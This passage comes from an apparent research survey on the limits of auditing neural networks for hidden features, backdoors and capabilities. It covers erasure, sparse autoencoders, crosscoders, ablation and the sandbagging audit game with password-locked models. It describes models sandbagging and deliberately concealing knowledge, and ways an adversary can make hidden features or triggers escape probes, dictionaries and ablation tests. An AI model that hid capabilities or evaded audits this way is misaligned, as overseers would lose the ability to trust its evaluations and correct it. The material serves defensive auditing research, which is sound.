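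Even when a representation is fully independent of a feature, an adversary with side information may be able to recover the feature. Suppose the feature is the product of a and b, and an eraser deletes b. No probe can then read the product from a, but anyone who learns b from another source can multiply it by a. A claim based on probes that a feature is absent therefore has to state what else the adversary may know.

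Erasure is also less exact on new data. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. Averaged over the pairs, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear leakage comes at least partly from estimating means and covariances on a finite sample. When the original signal is strong, the squared difference remaining between the group means after whitening is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of activations and n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser. The representations in these experiments had 768 activations, so a layer with 8,192 would need about 11 times as many examples for equally accurate erasure.

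### Patterns too fine to detect

An auditor can test directly whether the activations and the feature are independent, instead of choosing a class of probes. Such a test has a false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports dependence where there is none. When activations are continuous, any given test at a given sample size will also miss some patterns of dependence because they are too fine to detect.

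Suppose an activation is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Divide that range into 2⁶⁰ equal cells, and toss a fair coin for each cell to set the concept's value for every activation in it. The activation now determines the concept. But among a million random activations, the chance that any two share a cell is less than one in two million. If no two do, their labels are a million separate coin tosses, exactly as they would be if the concept were independent of the activation. A test on these samples with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore detects the dependence at most 5.00005% of the time, averaged over the possible patterns of coin tosses. For at least one fixed pattern, the test must do no better than this average.

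Rounding doesn't solve the problem, because four activations stored in 16 bits each already have 2⁶⁴ possible bit patterns.

*Discussion of 'Multivariate Fisher's independence test for multivariate dependence'* (2022) states that no test on continuous data has power against all forms of dependence at once, even if their strength is fixed. This is compatible with the guarantee that *BET on Independence* (2016) describes for most nonparametric tests, which is that they detect any one form of dependence with near certainty given enough data. The amount needed depends on the pattern, so an adversary who knows that the auditor will use a million examples can choose a pattern too fine to detect with that many. Most tests in practice are best at detecting smooth, coarse patterns. The auditor therefore still has to state which patterns the test could have found.

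Tests for leakage beyond what another variable reveals face a stricter limit when that variable is continuous. If it has only two values, like the diagnosis, the auditor can test each group separately. For continuous variables, *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) recalls a theorem by Shah and Peters about tests that, at a given sample size, keep their false-alarm rate at or below α for every distribution without such leakage. The probability that such a test detects real leakage is also never above α.

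Sutherland considers tests that meet the limit α only once they have enough data, and the amount needed may differ between distributions. For any such test and any ε above 0, some leakage exists that the test detects with a probability that approaches at most α + ε as the amount of data grows. Sutherland also constructs a test that detects every form of leakage with a probability above α, and leakage above a chosen threshold with a probability that approaches 1. An auditor who uses this test still cannot tell how much data a particular network requires.

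### Other layers and other positions

Even if no linear probe can read a feature at one layer, one may be able to read it at the next. If a layer contains a and b, each ±1, the next layer can compute |a + b| as the sum of two units, u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(−a − b). This sum is 2 when the product ab is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so a linear probe can read the product there, even though LEACE found nothing to remove at the previous layer.

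If the auditor applies LEACE at every layer, erasers fitted separately on the original network may fail when they run together, because erasing at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the erased activations to the second, fit it again there, and continue to the last layer. They used this procedure, called concept scrubbing, to remove linear information about parts of speech from language models. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently depended on the part-of-speech information.

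Scrubbing can still leave the concept available in nonlinear form. LEACE replaces u + v with its average because that sum determines the product. It leaves the difference u − v, which is 2 or −2 when the product is +1 and 0 when the product is −1. The next layer can compute |u − v| and recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks trained under such constraints would learn to get around them with nonlinear encodings.

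In a language model, the concept can also come from another position in the text, because each token has its own activations. If the auditor erases a concept only at the last token, an attention head can copy it back from an earlier one. Probing every position separately can also miss the concept. Suppose a is at one position and b at another. Each is independent of the product, so no probe of any class can read the product from either position alone. But an attention head can bring a and b to the same position, and the next layer can compute |a + b|. To rule this out, the auditor has to probe the positions jointly, which requires reading many more activations and, for a given accuracy, using many more examples.

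Even a successful erasure works only while the erasers are in place. They are separate steps added to the original computation, so an adversary who can edit the network can delete them and restore the original activations.

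## Features and circuits that interpretability tools fail to list

A probe can test only for a concept the auditor has thought of and can label. An auditor who doesn't know what an adversary may have hidden could instead try to list every feature the network computes and check that nothing forbidden is on the list. This shows that a feature is absent only if the list is complete, and current tools leave a lot out. Mapping a network's circuits has a similar problem, because removing a component can have no visible effect even when the network uses that component.

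### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

The usual tool for listing features is the sparse autoencoder. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer with n activations can represent far more than n features because only a few are active on any one input. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it approximates a layer's activation vector x by

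x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

Each d is a direction, each z measures how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant vector. The m directions form the dictionary, which often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the layer has activations. Researchers record the layer's activations on a large body of text and train the autoencoder on them:

1. The encoder calculates the z values from x. Most of them are 0.
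2. The decoder adds up the active directions to get x̂.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages activity with strength λ. Some newer designs limit the number of active entries directly. TopK keeps the k largest z values for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so the number of active entries can vary between inputs.

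The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls a dictionary's entries latents, because researchers still have to establish whether they match the network's features. Training a dictionary requires no labels, but it rewards only accurate reconstruction with little activity, and a dictionary can achieve that while missing many features.

### Rare features and dictionary size

Suppose a feature fires with probability p and adds a vector of length a to the activations. If the dictionary omits it and reconstructs everything else exactly, the average squared error is pa². For the firing unit, p is 2⁻³⁰ and a is 1, so the error is less than one billionth. The training data may also contain no input that activates the feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained their dictionaries for real language models on 500 million tokens, and a sample of 500 million random strings would have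 a 63% chance of not containing s.

They also measured how many features a dictionary misses, using synthetic data whose features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and created activation vectors by adding about 20 of them at a time. The rarest features appeared about 3 times per million vectors and the most common about 6 times per hundred. Four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, all explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

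Even when every feature was equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, so rarity was not the only cause. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance because it had found other directions that reconstructed the data reasonably well.

Newer designs can do much better in such tests. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used about 9,000 known features and a recovery score on which 1 is perfect. MP-SAE, a newer design, scored 0.98. TopK scored 0.61, BatchTopK scored 0.55, and Matryoshka, which must reconstruct the activations at several dictionary sizes, scored 0.17. These results are for a tail exponent of 0, which should mean the data had no long tail of rare features, so they don't show that MP-SAE would find a rare feature.

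Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so the auditor has to guess how large the dictionary should be. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary doesn't always help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents for an image model with concepts that people had labelled. The match improved up to 2,048 latents for TopK, but peaked at 512 for BatchTopK and then declined. For one rare concept, birds with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved for the matching latent showed such a bird.

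The usual quality scores may not show that features are missing. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with parts kept at or close to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for the ability to edit specific facts, while fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 and 0.72.

### Absorption into a more specific feature

A dictionary may have a latent for the right concept that fails to fire on some inputs where it should. Suppose a network represents "starts with s" by a direction f₁ and "is the word *short*" by a perpendicular direction f₂, both of length 1. On the word "short", the activation vector is f₁ + f₂. A dictionary with one latent for each direction must activate both, for a total activation of 2. If the second latent instead points along f₁ + f₂, it can reconstruct the vector without the first, with an activation of √2.

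Both reconstructions are exact, but the second is sparser, so training favours it. The "starts with s" latent then fires on other words beginning with s but not on "short". Researchers call this absorption. Similarly, a latent for explosives could fail to fire on one explosive because that explosive has its own latent.

*Tree SAE* (2026) describes the standard test for absorption. Researchers fit a linear probe to find the direction for a first letter, select the latents that best detect that letter, and count the cases those latents miss. *C²R* (2026) added a new training penalty that reduced the absorption score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.199 for BatchTopK to 0.059 without worsening reconstruction. A stronger penalty reduced the score to 0.043 but worsened reconstruction. Absorption was no higher for rare letters than for common ones. But first letters are unusually easy to label, and an auditor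 can't run this test for a concept nobody has thought of.

If two features always occur together in the data, the dictionary may have only one latent for both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If one of the features is harmless, an auditor who reads the latent's top examples could notice only that one.

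### The part the dictionary doesn't reconstruct

The difference between an activation x and the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is the reconstruction error, and features missing from the dictionary can remain in this error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activations can predict part of it. The paper hypothesizes that the predictable part consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned and features active on most inputs, and that the autoencoder itself introduces most of the rest.

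The error can be much larger than the headline figure suggests. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for ten language models. In many of these models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction has a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly, then

unexplained share of all variance = (1 − w) × unexplained share of the variance in other directions.

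In Qwen-2.5-7B, the main direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. The dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models tested, this missing share ranged from 12% to 33%.

Dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points also contain different latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five of the models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in a second dictionary, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. This happens because many combinations of latents can reconstruct the main direction equally well, and each training run finds a different combination.

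Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards solved much of this problem. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the main direction fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of latents had a match in another run. An auditor could reduce the risk of missing a feature by training several dictionaries, but all of them may miss the same rare features.

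### Comparing two models with a shared dictionary

An auditor with a trusted earlier version of a network could limit the audit to what later training added. A crosscoder does this by using one set of z values for both models and giving each latent a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction has zero length in the base model and substantial length in the fine-tuned chat model, the latent appears to be a feature that fine-tuning created. This implies that the base model lacks the feature, which is often false.

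In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace the false reports to the L1 penalty, which for each latent is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. They identify two problems, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a latent's direction from a model that does represent the concept, because the direction is short. If the latent's activation is fixed at 1 and a direction of length c would reconstruct the concept exactly in one of the models, the best length d minimises (c − d)² + λd, so d is c − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while the same concept with length 0.15 in the base model shrinks to 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's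 share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in the two models. If the concept has length 1 in both, one shared latent has an L1 penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two separate latents, one per model, have the same total penalty, λ + λ. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, but BatchTopK does, because it limits the number of active latents and the separate latents count as two.

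Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by calculating how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. Most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder reported as chat-only failed their test for being specific to the chat model, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The BatchTopK latents included some for harmful requests and for false statements by the user.

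Even the better crosscoder missed much of what fine-tuning had changed. The researchers passed the base model's activations through the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. Adding the differences captured by all the latents to those activations closed 59% of the gap over full responses. Combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. An auditor who read every chat-only latent could therefore miss a behaviour that depends on the error. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, and a backdoor could work by giving an existing feature a new trigger.

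### Units that respond to a missing concept

A network can also use a concept through a unit that activates when the concept is absent. Standard attribution methods miss the concept because they divide credit among the parts of the input, and an absent concept isn't one of them. Activation maximisation also misses it because the inputs that activate the unit most strongly don't contain the concept.

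Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to calculate the attribution for a class on images of other classes, so that another dog breed's snout, for example, would appear as evidence against "Irish setter". The second is to search for the input that minimises a unit's pre-activation, which can reveal what suppresses the unit.

They tested the second method on image classifiers. For each channel in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into one corner of each. In VGG19, an older image classifier, a random patch reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen for its low activation reduced it to 0.94. In the newer ResNet-50, the average was 0.18 with no patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a chosen one. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer.

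A biased model can appear fixed if an audit overlooks how the model uses the absence of a feature. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on skin lesion images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch. They tried to remove the bias by penalising attributions to the patch during training. The table gives the average accuracy on benign and malignant lesions.

| Training | No patches | Patches only on malignant lesions |
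|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the patch as evidence for "benign" | 77% | 41% |
| Same penalty, plus one on the patch as evidence against "malignant" | 81% | 59% |

After the first correction, the model still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, because it had learned to treat the patch's absence as a sign of malignancy. With both corrections, it matched the 81% scored by a model trained on unbiased images when there were no patches, but it still misclassified many malignant lesions with patches. All these experiments used image classifiers, so we don't yet know how often language models rely on the absence of a concept.

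### When removing a component changes nothing

To find circuits, researchers often use ablation, which means removing a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and checking whether the output changes. If the output doesn't change, the component may still be part of the computation.

Suppose a network has five copies of the firing unit, A to E, and outputs 1 only if four conditions hold:

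- A or C fires.
- A or D fires.
- B or C fires.
- B or E fires.

ReLU units can compute these conditions. If a and c are the activations of A and C, then ReLU(a + c) − ReLU(a + c − 1) is 1 when either unit fires and 0 otherwise. On the trigger s, all five units fire and the output is 1. Removing any single unit leaves the output at 1, because the remaining units still satisfy every condition. An auditor who removes the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that none matters, although removing A and C together disables the trigger.

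In language models, removing one component can also change what the remaining components contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed an attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed such compensation, and the same pattern appeared in other model families and sizes. The compensation was incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable change in the output.

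This compensation may not be a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some units constantly oppose a component, and that removing the component also removes the opposition. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). A later unit's contribution to the verdict followed

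E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is neutral. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. Suppose the core neurons contribute 5 to the correct answer and a counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −2. The total is normally 3. Removing the core signal also brings the counterweight's contribution to 0, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. With γ = −5, removing the signal would have no visible effect at all.

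Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. They chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. An auditor could still look for hidden opposition by varying a component's signal instead of only removing it.

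### Several circuits for the same behaviour

The network with five copies also shows that a behaviour can have more than one circuit. A set of units is sufficient if the network still outputs 1 on s after all other units are removed. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its units makes it insufficient. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B}, {A, C, E}, {B, C, D} and {C, D, E}, and the first and last share no units.

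An auditor who removes units in alphabetical order, undoing any removal that changes the output, is left with {C, D, E}. Removing them in reverse order leaves {A, B}. Each result correctly explains why the network outputs 1 on s, but neither shows that the other units are irrelevant. If a developer tried to remove the backdoor by deleting A and B, the trigger would still work through C, D and E.

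Finding the smallest circuit is hard in general. The example extends to m units and any list of conditions, each requiring at least one unit from a given group to fire. The smallest sufficient set of units is then the smallest set that includes a member of every group. Finding it is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Removing units one at a time quickly produces a minimal set, but that set may be much larger than the smallest one. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest set or always confirm that no set of at most k units is sufficient.

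This holds even for a single known input and a network whose structure the auditor fully understands. If the circuit must reproduce the network's output on every allowed input, checking even one candidate can be as hard as verifying a whole network. Trained networks may often be easier than the worst case, but an adversary can build in redundancy.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network nevertheless has a unique ideal explanation. They require an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer as well as its output. By that standard, an explanation of the five-unit network that mentions only A and B is incomplete, because C, D and E also fire. This standard resolves the ambiguity in this example but requires the auditor to account for everything the network computes.

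### Whether interpretability can support a claim of no deception

Researchers disagree about whether these gaps will shrink enough for an auditor to rely on interpretability. The argument for relying on it is that a deceptive AI system could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set a goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, while acknowledging that much more research was needed (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*).

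Such hopes depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let neural networks generalise to new data. They argue that interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. Even if it is true, it may not cover a planted trigger, because a network can store a response to one particular input without generalising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may contain memorised answers and collections of faulty rules of thumb.

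Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept the argument that interpretability can be highly reliable, but he rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough, and suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He thinks optimists about interpretability rightly criticise behavioural tests but overlook equally serious problems with interpretability, such as superposition and the errors in current tools.

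He objects to absence claims because an auditor who finds no deception circuit may have missed it. He asks in the post, "How much of the model do you need to understand? 90%? 99%? 99.99%?" One reader replied that an auditor who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where a deception circuit might be. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the small parts of a model they address. A further objection was that a dictionary's reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't describe, for instance in the exact values of its latents. If so, running only the "understood" part could also run the hidden behaviour.

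The two positions are partly compatible, because finding most problems is a weaker goal than showing that a particular one is absent. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being deceptive before it is tested. If a tool finds 90% of deceptive models and raises no false alarms, a clean result still leaves a 2.4% chance of deception. Lowering that to 0.1% would require a tool that finds 99.6% of deceptive models. Nobody has measured a detection rate that high, and in AuditBench the tools that used a model's activations did worse than the best prompting methods.

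Nanda still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one of several layers of protection, and he is less certain about what automated researchers might achieve. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and now tests its methods on concrete safety tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested, in which simply steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

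## Telling a missing capability from a hidden one

Because no tool can yet list everything a network computes, auditors of language models mostly test for a capability by setting tasks and scoring the answers. A wrong answer has at least three possible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge. It may have the knowledge but deliberately withhold it, which is called sandbagging. Or it may have knowledge that the auditor's prompts fail to elicit, for instance because it was never trained to use the tools the test provides.

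Scores alone can't show whether a model lacks a capability or is hiding it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions. If it deliberately gets all of those wrong and guesses the rest, it scores 5%, which is suspicious because guessing on every question gives 25%. But if it correctly answers a quarter of the questions it knows, it scores 25% and looks like a model that knows nothing. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect for this reason, since an auditor has to measure it against a capability that may be unknown.

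### An elicitation budget and a control

An auditor can state the claim without mentioning intentions. Let S(M, e) be the score of model M under elicitation method e, which may be a prompt, a set of tools or a fine-tuning run. The capability is absent at threshold τ within budget B if

max S(M, e) ≤ τ, over all methods e that cost at most B.

Nobody can try every method, so a low score is worth only as much as the recall of the methods tried.

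Since enough fine-tuning can teach almost any capability, the auditor also needs a control to tell teaching from recovery, namely a comparable model that never trained on the capability. If T(M) is the amount of training the audited model needs to reach the threshold and T(C) is the amount the control needs, the useful number is

T(M) / T(C).

A ratio well below 1 means the audited model had a head start, while a ratio near 1 suggests that both models learned the capability from scratch.

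The silent unit needs only a change of 1 in its constant b to fire on s, while a control unit with 30 random weights of +1 or −1 would need about 15 sign changes as well as the right constant.

The right control for a capability is a model that never trained on any instance of it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular training examples from removing a whole concept. A model that missed only the listed examples may have learned the concept from others. Even a good control may not score zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained without the material that TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, asks models to forget. A considerable share of the model's answers still contained the supposedly missing information. A proper control for a large commercial model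 could cost about as much to train as the model itself.

### The sandbagging audit game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect hidden capabilities. In the experiment, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five language models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included coding, science questions, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

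The two sandbagging models were password-locked, meaning they underperformed unless a secret cue appeared in the prompt. The cue let the red team prove the capability was still there. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms. The table shows the blue team's overall credence that each model was sandbagging, first without and then with permission to train the models.

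| Model | What the red team made | Sandbagging | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B that imitates the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B that imitates the smaller model on hacking tasks | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A model that overuses double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A model that sometimes switches languages | No | 91% | 49% |
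| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team had 160 person-hours without training and classified one of the five models correctly. It then had 80 person-hours with training and classified two correctly. Coin tosses would average 2.5 correct. The team's credences that each model was sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because winning required a credence of at least 90% for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every benign one.

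In the phase without training, the auditing team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It found nothing suspicious about Cedar and concluded that it was the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Yew's mistakes came from a real lack of capability, but the auditing team expected a more capable model and found them suspicious. Some prompts also raised the scores of benign models more than Cedar's.

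Linear probes for deception pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The double negatives had triggered the same kind of probe on Baobab and Oak. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites other evidence that such probes vary between models and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

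After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the weights, which had exposed some sandbagging models in earlier work. On average, a model's best score under noise was 9% above its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging and 4% above on tasks where it performed well. The results for the two kinds of task overlapped too much for reliable detection.

### One demonstration

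Training worked much better. For each model and task, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, fine-tuned the audited model on it for many passes, and kept the pass with the largest gain. This raised Cedar's scores above what the password unlocked. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on hacking tasks. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 13 from the password.

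The demonstration had to come from the right task to reveal a hidden capability. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged on many tasks and the training undid much of that behaviour at once. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect on its hacking score, so the blue team wrongly cleared it.

Benign models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, and the trusted reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The team could use only the reference model as a control, and it was a poor match for Cedar and Oak, which had almost nine times as many parameters.

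Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on demonstrations of the test task before measuring a dangerous capability. This training removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance, so an auditor checking for absence doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging. If the score stays low after training, the capability is more likely to be missing.

That inference has several weak points. Someone has to supply a correct demonstration, which may be impossible for open-ended research. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge results, but a model could defeat it by never trying the actions that would earn a reward. A model might also perform well only when it detects that it is in training. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to protect their own goals. However, a model that has to reason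 its way to sandbagging may be easier to catch, because a monitor can read its reasoning. The red team trained its models to sandbag directly, so they produced no such reasoning. Taylor and colleagues make no claim about detection rates, because they had only ten test models (including five from a practice round) and one blue team.

Asking models directly whether they are sandbagging isn't reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models and to known sandbagging models, including Cedar and Oak. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions, for example saying it had been trained to imitate a weaker model, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions.

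### Concealment and model size

Detecting concealment from outputs may get harder as models grow. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models conceal what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars, through training or an instruction in the prompt. They then had each model write short stories on unrelated themes and trained a classifier to tell the concealing models from honest ones. The classifier was 98% accurate when models had been trained to conceal and 63% accurate when they had been prompted to, compared with 50% for guessing.

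Training was easy to detect because it damaged the models, making their stories less fluent and more repetitive. Training also hid Cedar's abilities, but the blue team found no traces in its transcripts, so the damage may come from the methods that Ashok and colleagues used. They trained models to fail on a topic, whereas Cedar was trained to copy a real model's behaviour.

When models were prompted to conceal a capability, detection got worse as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than guessing, even after training on outputs from the audited model itself. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the three GPT models, so the Qwen3 series gives clearer evidence about the effect of size. On the largest models, the classifier gave every story the same label, and using a bigger classifier didn't help.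 The traces of concealment may be very faint, but these results don't show that there are none. An auditor who controls the whole prompt can avoid the problem by leaving out the instruction to conceal, which is one reason Ashok and colleagues want auditors to have the weights.

### Reading an answer the model withholds

White-box access also lets an auditor look for the right answer inside the network. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique, the Concealed Information Test, which mixes a true detail of a crime with plausible decoys and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one. Dingeto's method, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), gives a model a question with several candidate answers and records the activations x at the last token of each candidate. It has three steps:

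1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each one, subtract the average activations of the wrong options from the activations of the correct option. The average of these differences is a direction, w.
2. For a new question, give each option j the score rⱼ = w·xⱼ.
3. Take the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises.

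Suppose activations have only two coordinates and, on the known questions, correct options average (3, 1) and wrong ones (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0). If the options A to D of a new question have first coordinates of 0.5, 2, 1 and 0, their scores are 1, 4, 2 and 0, and PIR picks B.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to contradict what they knew. PIR still picked the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models didn't know, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Ten known questions were enough for PIR to reach 0.82 on one model. The network also seems to use the direction w, since adding it to the activations of a wrong option made the model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

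PIR was also accurate on two sandbagging models that other researchers trained. Its accuracy was 0.93 on a password-locked model and 0.90 on one that also had circuit-breaking, additional training that makes the lock harder to undo. Its accuracy fell to 0.63 on a model that Dingeto trained to imitate a weaker one, the tactic that worked for Cedar.

An auditor who doesn't know the correct answers can measure the gap

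D = highest score − score of the option that the model chose.

In the toy example, D is 3 if the model answers A and 0 if it answers B. A large gap suggests that the model recognises one answer and gives another. To calibrate this test, the auditor needs a copy of the model from before any sandbagging or unlearning. Dingeto measured how often a randomly chosen concealed answer had a larger gap than a randomly chosen unknown one. This happened 72% of the time for one of Dingeto's own models, 89% for the password-locked model and 85% for the circuit-broken one. Combining the gap with clues from the outputs raised the last two figures to 93% and 90%.

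The result was different when Dingeto used Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to send the activations for unwanted material in a misleading direction. PIR's accuracy on that material fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to its 0.35 on unknown questions. On two models that others had trained to unlearn material, it fell from 0.85 to 0.36 and from 0.91 to 0.46, so some of the signal survived in the second. In a run meant to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy in biology also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68, which suggests that the unlearning affected more than its target.

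PIR therefore distinguishes a model that withholds an answer from one that cannot produce it when it is used. It can't distinguish unlearned knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Unlike the erasure theorems for linear probes, PIR has no guarantee, and a model trained to evade it can defeat it.

### Relearning after unlearning

An auditor can test whether unlearning removed knowledge from the weights by fine-tuning the model on the topic and comparing it with a control. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, from which they aimed to remove knowledge of biology. One model was trained on everything and then put through RMU, an unlearning method. The controls were trained on data with the biology material filtered out. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was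 half biology, until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Trained with Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

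The unlearned model needed about one seventh as much training as the controls, so it had retained a large advantage. The model trained without biology articles is arguably the fairer control, because the stricter filter also removed related subjects that could help a model learn biology. Neither control's training data was entirely free of biology, since articles on other subjects mention it.

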